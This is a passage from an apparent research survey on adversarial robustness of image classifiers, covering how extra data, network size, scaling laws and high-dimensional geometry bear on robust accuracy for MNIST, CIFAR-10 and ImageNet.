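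MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so thresholding the pixels should reduce the number of examples a robust classifier needs. It should do little for colour photographs. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's first layer with two fixed channels, which turn each pixel x into max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). On MNIST, the modified networks reached a given robust accuracy with significantly fewer examples, even though the change could only reduce what they could represent. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

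These results confirm the prediction. Gradient masking is less of a concern here than with thermometer encoding, because raising a black pixel by up to ε leaves both channels at zero. The MNIST result was not very surprising, since Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that robust MNIST networks learn thresholds by themselves. The linear view also implied a benefit on MNIST, but it gave no reason to expect that benefit to disappear on photographs.

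### Extra photographs

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on parts of three datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before robust accuracy did. If CIFAR-10 is similar, adding images should make networks trained on it more robust.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), tested this using pictures without reliable labels. Adversarially trained networks classified far more unperturbed images correctly than attacked ones, so their main problem was that they changed correct answers under attack. Training a network to keep its answers stable does not require knowing whether those answers are correct. Both groups proved that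 in the two-Gaussian model, unlabelled examples can replace nearly all the additional labelled ones.

Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label the new pictures, and then adversarially trained a second network on both sets. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%. Without the extra pictures, the same network reached 50.8% under the same training settings, and 54.1% when they changed the settings and stopped training at the best point.

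Their SVHN experiment is cleaner because the extra pictures came with the dataset. Adding 531,000 unlabelled photographs to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it to 86.4%. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks whose robustness they could certify mathematically, and extra pictures raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

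Uesato and colleagues found a smaller gain on CIFAR-10. With 200,000 extra pictures, a 34-layer network had 62.18% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 57.11% for a network of the same depth that others had trained without them. Under a stronger attack, the figures were 53.35% and 52.58%. With 500,000 extra pictures, accuracy was 48.99%, lower than with none. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to the larger set containing more pictures unlike those in CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues also added 500,000 pictures, but chose them with the help of a classifier trained to recognise irrelevant ones, and did not see this drop.

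Schmidt and colleagues first predicted that suitable extra data would make adversarially trained networks more robust, and another group's independent tests confirmed it. The certified results rule out weak attacks as the explanation for the gain. If adversarial examples came only from linearity or the geometry of high dimensions, there would be no reason to expect so large a gain.

### Generated images

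*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) then added generated images to adversarial training, rather than more photographs. The images came from a diffusion model, a program that learns to create new pictures resembling those it was trained on, in this case only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images labelled a million generated ones. Accuracy under attack rose from 54.44% to 60.73% for a 28-layer network and from 57.14% to 63.58% for a 70-layer network. Across ten training runs without the generated images, the 28-layer network's result had varied by only about 0.4 points.

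The table lists comparisons in which researchers added training images but kept the network the same. The perturbation budget is 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| Test set and network | Images added | Robust accuracy without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 500,000 from the web | 50.8% (54.1% with early stopping) | 62.5% | Carmon and colleagues |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 531,000 photographs | 75.3% | 86.0% | Carmon and colleagues |
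| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 1 million generated | 54.4% | 60.7% | Gowal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 1 million generated | 57.1% | 63.6% | Gowal and colleagues |
| SVHN, 28 layers | 1 million generated | 56.8% | 60.9% | Gowal and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 152 layers, 4/255 | Generated images | 44.4% | 45.3% | Gowal and colleagues |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the theory that prompted the search for more data. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every procedure that starts from the same n examples, including one that first trains an image generator on them. If CIFAR-10 contained too little information for 60% robust accuracy, a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 could not have supplied the rest. Either earlier training methods failed to use some of the information in the 50,000 images, or the generator's design added useful assumptions about what pictures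 look like. Schmidt and colleagues had allowed for the second possibility, writing that prior knowledge could get around their bound.

There is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't make full use of the images it already has. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes how robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training while it keeps rising on training images. This robust overfitting disappeared when the researchers added 500,000 images from the web. But they also reached 60.07% robust accuracy without extra images, compared with a previous best of 57.14%, by pasting patches of training images into one another and averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

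Even poor generated images can improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million blurry images. Using these for a fifth of each training batch raised the 28-layer network's robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Better generators helped more. With 100 million images from the diffusion model and longer training, the 70-layer network reached 66.10%, compared with 65.87% for the best network trained with real images from the web.

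The gain almost vanished on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, though Gowal and colleagues trained for fewer passes on it. Other researchers have made progress on ImageNet mostly without more data. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 robust ImageNet models, and 29 of them use no additional training data. One of the 30 has a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255.

### Network size and the rise from 47% to 74%

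Mądry and colleagues had predicted that robust networks would need to be larger, and experiments that changed only the network confirmed this. Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks reached a robust accuracy of 50.64% with 18 layers, 54.44% with 28 and 57.14% with 70, though the 28- and 70-layer networks were also much wider than the 18-layer one. Uesato and colleagues used the same 200,000 extra images but deepened the network from 34 to 106 layers, which raised robust accuracy under the stronger attack from 53.35% to 56.30%.

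Network size and data can partly replace each other. With 100 million generated images and longer training, the 18-layer network reached 58.50%, more than the 70-layer network reached without the extra images and training.

The record on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% in 2018 to about 74% in 2024, and data account for only part of the rise. Mądry and colleagues reached 44%, and better training methods alone raised this to about 54% in networks of similar depth. A million generated images added 6 points, and the 70-layer network added another 3. A hundred times as many images and longer training then brought the result to 66%. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with a network of the same design and images from better generators. The exact contribution of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, because one that helps a small network may help a large one less.

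### Scaling laws and the current record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how size, data and image quality work together. They adversarially trained eight sizes of wide residual network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came in seven levels of quality. The networks saw almost every image only once, so that a larger dataset always meant new images. One of the three formulas they fitted was

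loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. B and E depend on image quality, and E is the part of the loss that no increase in N or D removes. The fitted formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images that they had left out of the fit.

With good images, the most efficient way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Under the formula, the best use of ten times the computation is about three times as many parameters and slightly more than three times as many images. By that standard, earlier record-holders had too many parameters for their data. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% and beat the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues by almost a point.

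Their largest network was trained on 500 million generated images mixed with real ones. Its accuracy is 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), it still held first place for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024. The record network took just over 10^21 operations. Bartoldson and colleagues call 90% the human level because people in a small study also mislabelled about a tenth of the attacked images.

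These forecasts are less reliable than the measurements because the formula extends a trend across nine orders of magnitude of computation, and all the networks shared one general design and one training method. E might reflect a limit of that method rather than of the task. Rebuffi and colleagues show that a better method can gain several points without more data or a larger network. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly conclude that further progress needs more efficient training and better designs.

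### Cases where more data does not help

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* that the difference in error between robust and ordinary classifiers can grow with more training data, using Gaussian and binary models like those of Schmidt and colleagues. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that the effect of more data depends on the attacker's budget. More data helps when the budget is small. With a medium budget, error can fall, rise and fall again as data increase, and with a large budget it starts to rise almost at once.

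A linear example shows how this can happen. A robust learner ignores any coordinate whose estimated average signal is smaller than ε, because the attacker could reverse it. With few examples, the estimates for some weak coordinates are too high, so the learner keeps them, and they help it classify unperturbed inputs. With more examples, the estimates become more accurate, and the learner drops these coordinates and loses that help.

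Both papers concern error on unperturbed inputs, so they don't contradict the prediction that more data raises robust accuracy. The harm they describe has not appeared in the CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255. The extra pictures of Carmon and colleagues raised ordinary accuracy from 85.8% to 89.7% and also raised robust accuracy. The one clear case of extra data reducing robust accuracy is the 500,000-picture set of Uesato and colleagues, and a likely explanation is that the pictures were unsuitable.

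A more serious problem for the data account is that extra data has not made networks robust under standard training. Carmon and colleagues also used their 500,000 extra images to train a network without adversarial examples. It classified 96.4% of unperturbed test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Even CLIP, an image-text model trained on about 400 million captioned images, is easy to fool.

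In the two-Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust once it has enough examples, even without adversarial training. If photographs behaved in the same way, standard training on a large enough dataset would produce robust networks, but it has not done so on any dataset tried so far. Robust learning may still need more examples, as the model implies, but the model leaves out whatever makes standard training produce fragile classifiers when data are plentiful.

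Schmidt and colleagues attributed the difficulty of robust training "at least partially" to a shortage of examples, and they used adversarial training in their experiments. They never claimed that data alone would solve the problem. The title of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) comes closest to that claim, but the paper proves only for a specific Gaussian problem that robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. It also reports that unlabelled data helped in experiments, without claiming that it solved the problem. Carmon and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data would always close the gap. The plateau near 90% and the failure of standard training are therefore evidence against the claim that more data is enough for photographs, which these researchers did not make.

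### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a mathematical reason why robust networks might have to be large. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. A small constant means that small perturbations have small effects. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. For a wide range of data distributions, they proved that its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

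√(nd/p)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the noise. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof assumes a data distribution where a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs. The probability that a given smooth function matches n noisy labels therefore shrinks exponentially in nd. A model family with p parameters effectively contains a number of different functions that grows exponentially in p, so p has to be about as large as nd for one of them to match the labels.

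Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, but warned that the comparison was speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. They argued that digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels allow, and replaced d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. The fit is loose, and it is an accommodation because they knew the results when they chose the range of dimensions.

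Bubeck and Sellke used their law of robustness to predict that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a network of about a billion parameters and raised the record for L-infinity robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points. This improvement fits the law, but the training set had also grown to about a billion images, and the network was still at least ten times smaller than the predicted minimum. The prediction remains untested, and it will be hard to judge unless someone specifies how robust a "good" model has to be.

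The law also explains little about CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10's effective dimension is smaller than its number of colour values by the same ratio as for MNIST, the law requires about 3 million to 30 million parameters, and the wide networks of 2018 already had tens of millions. Those networks could fit the training images under attack, as one would expect from the law, but their robustness did not carry over to test images, which the law does not cover.

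Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks and datasets should grow together. This agrees with the law, which also makes p proportional to n, but it doesn't help test the law, because earlier research found about the same rule for language models trained without any attacks.

### Computational hardness

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, finding it could take too long. The first of two results that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* is that, for a broad set of tasks, a learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples if one exists. This fits with the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues, because √d times as many examples is still a manageable number.

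They then constructed a task in which a simple linear classifier has high ordinary accuracy and a robust classifier also exists, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn the robust one. Statistical query algorithms learn only from averages over the data. Many standard learning methods can work this way, including versions of gradient descent. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) later built more hard tasks of this kind from assumptions used in cryptography.

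The results show that computation can be the obstacle, but not that it is the obstacle for photographs. Carmon and colleagues listed them as "possible computational barriers". Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily with extra data and larger networks, which should have made almost no difference if CIFAR-10 were as hard as the constructed task. A milder claim, that learning robust classifiers of photographs is possible but takes an enormous amount of computation, agrees with the estimate of 10^30 operations. But that estimate describes one training method, while a hardness proof has to cover every efficient algorithm of its type, so the computational account remains untested for image classifiers.

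### Telling the shortages apart

Robust accuracy on the training set distinguishes a shortage of data from a shortage of capacity. If a network resists attacks on its training images but fails on test images, it needs more data or a better way of using it. This was true of the CIFAR-10 networks of 2018. When Uesato and colleagues added several hundred thousand images, robust accuracy was low even on the training set and deeper networks improved it, so capacity had become part of the problem.

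The effect of computation is harder to isolate, because larger networks and datasets also need more computation to train. The best test would use a task known to have a robust classifier that the network is large enough to represent. If training still failed to find one with unlimited examples, the cause would be the training algorithm.

Gowal and colleagues came close to such a test. They used an image generator called BigGAN in place of real data, so that they could draw as many training and test images as they liked. When all the training images came from BigGAN, networks of every size got close to zero robust error on new BigGAN images. When 99% of the training images were blurry Gaussian pictures instead, the 70-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 17 points.

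For BigGAN's images, neither capacity nor computation was an obstacle to robustness once the data were good enough. This is the strongest evidence for the data account, but generated images tend to be less varied than photographs, which may make them easier to classify robustly. A similar test on photographs would need many millions of new pictures chosen in the same way as CIFAR-10's own. Comparing networks trained on equal numbers of these photographs and of recent generated images would also show how far the generated images fall short of real ones.

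## The view that high dimension makes vulnerability unavoidable

Better data, larger networks and better training have all raised robust accuracy, but these gains don't show how far it can rise. In 2018 several groups proved theorems implying that, for some kinds of data, it cannot rise far. If a classifier gets even a small fraction of such data wrong, almost every input is close to one it gets wrong, whatever the classifier's design or training. The theorems are correct, so the dispute is about whether they apply to photographs.

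### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Whichever direction is called north, about 95% of the sphere's surface in 500 dimensions lies within 0.09 of the equator.

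Suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. Heights above the equator are almost exactly Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.045, and 1% of a Gaussian lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The cap begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.104, so a typical point is only about 0.1 from an error, while two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

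Arranging the errors differently would not help. A classical isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all error sets covering a given share of the sphere, a cap is on average the furthest from a random point. For any classifier with error rate μ on the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises this distance from 0.10 to 0.21. The phenomenon is called concentration of measure.

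### The theorems and their assumptions

The argument has the same form for other data. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let α be its probability. The expansion of E is the set of all inputs within distance ε of E, which are the inputs that an attacker can turn into errors. So

robust error ≥ h(α, ε)

where h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that the expansion of any set of probability α can have. This inequality holds for every data distribution and follows almost at once from the definitions. It becomes a serious limit only if h is close to 1 for small α and ε, and to prove that, each group had to assume something about the data.

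Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, made the most general assumption, that the data distribution is concentrated. In a concentrated distribution, a small expansion of the error set covers half of the inputs, and another small expansion covers nearly all of them. Their theorem includes the sphere and the Gaussian distribution as special cases. It also covers any input made of n independent parts, where an attacker needs to change on the order of √n parts. Photographs do not meet that condition, because the colours of neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

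Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images from a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. Smooth means that changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t. If no class makes up more than half of the images, at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η² / 2L²)

of them change class under some perturbation of length η. For η = 2L this is 83%. With suitable scaling, the images have a typical length of about √d, so a perturbation of 2L is relatively small when d is large and L is not.

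Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assumed only that the data are not too densely packed. They treated images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to spreading the class evenly over the cube. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

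1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.97% in any number of dimensions, even though a distance of 1 is small compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55. But U could be enormous for photographs. If the images of a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 colour values, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, far above the usual 0.5. The same formula applies to L-infinity perturbations, and at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number, and so no guarantee, even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the main cause of vulnerability is the data distribution rather than the dimension.

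The theorems about generators and packed data concern the boundary between classes rather than the set of errors, so they also apply to perfect classifiers and to people. If images came from a smooth generator with a very large d, tiny changes would alter what people see in them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi drew this conclusion themselves. Anyone who believes that people are robust to small changes has to reject the assumption that natural images come from such a generator.

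They also compared their limit with real networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. According to the limit, at least a quarter of the images must change class under perturbations no longer than 10% of the image's length. Perturbations of 0.2% were enough to change that share for an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for a comparable network with standard training. The theorem therefore permits classifiers about fifty times as robust as the adversarially trained one.

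Researchers still use isoperimetric arguments. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies them to convolutional networks with random weights.

### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer and colleagues tested their theorem on an artificial task whose data distribution they knew exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. They first trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

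They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns each perturbed point to its own sphere after every step, so any error the attack finds is a valid input with an unambiguous label. On average, the attack found an error 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

To compare networks with the theoretical optimum, they trained 60 networks of three designs: the same small ReLU network, a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and a network whose hidden units square their inputs. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Several times during training, they used a million points to estimate each network's error rate and 100 attacks to estimate the average distance to the nearest error.

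For all three designs, the measured distances were close to the largest that the theorem allows at the measured error rate. A few were slightly above it, probably because PGD does not always find the nearest error. The comparison left out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to measure. For the network with no errors in 20 million points, the largest distance the formula allows is at least 0.22, so its distance of 0.18 was somewhat below the maximum.

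The theorem shows that the distances can't exceed the optimum, but they could have fallen far below it. They came close to it, which is good evidence that, on this task, the error rate largely determines how close the adversarial examples are. The network with squaring units did no better than the ReLU networks, which also counts against linearity as a general explanation.

The squaring network also shows where the last few errors come from. It rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates, and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. When trained on unlimited data, it learned 500 correct weights and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its weights were outside the correct range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates,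 so the wrong weights average out, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. But an attacker can move a point towards the coordinates with the worst weights, so that they no longer average out.

When Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network from perfect weights, further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

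Vulnerability was therefore avoidable on the spheres, given enough data and a suitable network. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to avoid it. In high dimensions, two random points on the same sphere are almost exactly √2 times its radius apart. If a program links every pair of points closer than slightly more than √2 times the inner radius, the points on the inner sphere form one large cluster and those on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small perturbation barely changes these distances, so a simple classifier based on the links is almost perfect even under attack.

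The task is also less like image classification than it seems. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so the nearest error was more than halfway to the other sphere. For the airplane and automobile photographs that Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard studied, changes of about a tenth of the distance between the classes were enough to cause errors.

Gilmer and colleagues also questioned whether their result applies to real images. If it applied to MNIST, networks would have errors about as far away as their error rates allow. They cut the space along the direction in which digits vary most and found a set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

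### Measuring concentration in real images

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so researchers have estimated h from samples. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for a set that contains a given share of the images and whose expansion adds as few others as possible. They limited the sets they considered, because an unrestricted search could pick out isolated training images and appear to find a set that hardly expands. For L-infinity budgets, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a box, and took everything outside the boxes as the error set. They proved that the best result from such sets approaches the true h as the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

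On CIFAR-10, they found a set containing 5.94% of the test images that grew to 18.13% when expanded by 8/255. They then looked for a set about as large as the test error of the network of Mądry and colleagues, which was 12.70%. The one that grew least contained 14.22% of the images and expanded to 29.21%, while attacks on the network succeeded on 52.96%. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the expanded set contained 8.28% of the images and attacks succeeded on 10.70%, which suggested that geometry might explain most of the remaining vulnerability there.

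It did not, because the search had missed much better sets. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. The L-infinity distance from an image x to a half-space with weights w and offset b is

(w·x + b) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

for images outside it. A good choice of w is one for which w·x varies a lot between images although the sum in the denominator is small. Very few images then lie just outside the boundary.

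For a Gaussian distribution with independent, equally variable coordinates, they proved that the best half-space uses only one coordinate. The equivalent for photographs would be a classifier that is wrong only when one particular pixel exceeds a high brightness threshold. An attacker who can change that pixel by 8 of its 255 brightness steps can push few additional images over the threshold, and changing the other pixels has no effect.

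The half-space search also did well on a test with a known answer. In a 784-dimensional Gaussian, a set of probability 50% must expand to at least 84.13% when each coordinate can change by one standard deviation. The search found a set that expands to 84.18%, while the box method found none that expands to less than 100%.

On CIFAR-10, a half-space containing 5.22% of the images grew to contain only 6.28% when expanded by 8/255, and 7.34% when expanded by twice as much. Geometry therefore allows a classifier with about 5% test error to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, which is above the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues projected from their scaling formulas. On MNIST, the region expanded by 0.3 contained 1.75% of the images when half-spaces were used, compared with 7.24% for boxes.

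Apart from sampling error, all of these figures can err in only one direction, because a search that misses the best set underestimates the ceiling on robust accuracy. The MNIST network's proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32% is above the 91.72% ceiling from the first estimate.

| Data, budget and estimate | Test error | Robust accuracy that geometry allows | Best classifier at the time | Best in 2026 |
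|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3: boxes, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues | 1.35% | 91.72% | 89.30% | At least 93.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3: half-spaces, Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% | 98.25% | At least 93.32% | At least 93.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: boxes, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues | 14.22% | 70.79% | 47.04% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: boxes, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues | 5.94% | 81.87% | 47.04% | 73.71% |
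| CIFAR-10, 8/255: half-spaces, Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 93.72% | 66% | 73.71% |

The CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% is higher than the 70.79% in the third row, but the network that set it has a test error of only 6.3%, so the fourth and fifth rows are the fairer comparison.

An error set that covers 5% of CIFAR-10 images and expands to only 6.28% under attack shows that the geometry of the data does not force every classifier with 5% test error to fail on half of all attacked images. The classifier with this error set gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space and a false one inside it, so an engineer would already need a perfect source of labels to build it. Both groups of researchers point out that the existence of such a function does not imply that any training method could find it. The gap between 93.7% and 73.7% could come from poor training methods, too little data,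 or a task that no practical algorithm can learn robustly.

The prediction that any imperfect image classifier must be vulnerable has therefore failed for these datasets at the usual perturbation limits. Gilmer and colleagues had proposed it only as a hypothesis. The theorems still apply to data with the required properties, and they might apply to photographs at much larger limits.

### Labels and ambiguous images

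These measurements ignore the labels. Assigning every CIFAR-10 image to a random class would leave h unchanged, although the task would become impossible to learn. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argued that this makes the estimated ceilings too high. They gave the example of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The set that expands least is a half-space at the far edge of one cloud, where every neighbouring point has the same label. Any sensible learner classifies those points correctly and makes its mistakes where the clouds overlap.

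They therefore required the error set to consist of images that people find hard to label. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they used labels from many people and computed

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassify have an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans searched only for error sets with an average score of at least 0.17.

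For classifiers with at least 8% test error, this lowered the ceiling on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network of the time reached 66%. In this comparison, ambiguous images account for about 8 points of the lost robustness, and the other 16 points are unexplained. The 2026 record has halved that 16-point gap, but its test error is below the 8% minimum that the comparison assumes.

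The true ceiling could be higher than 82%. Zhang and Evans placed boxes one at a time, which may miss the best arrangement, and a similar search had underestimated the unrestricted ceiling by about 12 points. The restriction to ambiguous images also reflects the mistakes existing networks make, and future networks might make different ones.

A small test with a network from Carmon and colleagues suggests that ambiguity matters, but only for a few images. When the network skipped the 2% of test images with the highest scores, its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%, compared with 59.5% on the full set. The largest possible gain was 1.2 points, if the network had failed on every skipped image.

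### Pairs that no classifier can separate

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, took labels into account in a different way. If a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can change both into the picture halfway between them. A classifier has to give that picture a single label, so it gets at most one of the two right.

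The best limit comes from matching as many cats as possible with dogs that are close enough for the attacker to make the two identical. This is an optimal transport problem, which means moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for a pair the attacker can make identical and 1 for any other pair. If the two classes are equally common and 20% of each can be matched, every classifier fails on at least 10% of attacked inputs. Unlike the concentration theorems, this limit does not assume that the classifier makes any errors on unperturbed inputs. It is exact if every possible classifier is allowed.

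The transport approach explains nothing about images at the usual L-infinity budgets, because almost no pairs of images from different classes are close enough together. Prescott and colleagues note that the resulting lower limit on robust error is close to zero. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the approach and derives limits from the geometry of each class in high dimensions, but those limits also depend on how the classes are distributed.

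Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They call such a class concentrated. This kind of concentration helps robustness, because a class packed into a tiny region can be far from everything else. The term is easily confused with concentration of measure, which makes every set of noticeable probability close to nearly all the data.

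Requiring the data to occupy a tiny volume is less strict than it sounds, because in 3,072 dimensions, reducing a ball's radius by 1% leaves less than a ten-trillionth of its volume. A tiny volume also doesn't guarantee robustness, since the regions for two classes may touch. But if the regions for different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest region, and no perturbation of size ε or less will change its answer for any point in those regions.

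This agrees with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which no longer guarantees adversarial examples when U is large. Natural images seem to occupy a very small part of the space of possible images, since random pixels almost never produce a recognisable object. On this argument, robust classifiers can exist in high dimension, but the proof does not show how to learn one.

### Errors under random noise

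Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied noisy copies of a single photograph, so they didn't need to know the distribution of photographs. They asked whether a network's error rate on these copies predicts how close the nearest adversarial example is to the original photograph.

The prediction starts from a flat decision boundary at distance d from the image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value moves the image towards or away from the boundary by an amount that also has standard deviation σ. If noisy copies cross the boundary with probability μ, then

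d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance d to the nearest error is about 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A network can therefore classify 99% of the noisy copies of an image correctly and still have an error about 24 times closer to the original than those copies typically are.

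Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of its noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the results were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

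The fit is looser for individual images. With noise at a level of 0.08, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away from the photograph. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, and an attack allowed any label found an error at 0.024.

These results confirm the prediction as a rule of thumb for networks without adversarial training, but they do little to separate the geometric view from the linear one, because the formula assumes a flat boundary, which a nearly linear network would have. They also don't show whether adversarial examples exist because networks make errors in noise, or whether the errors occur because the boundary is close. Neither account explains why networks fail on noisy pictures that people can recognise.

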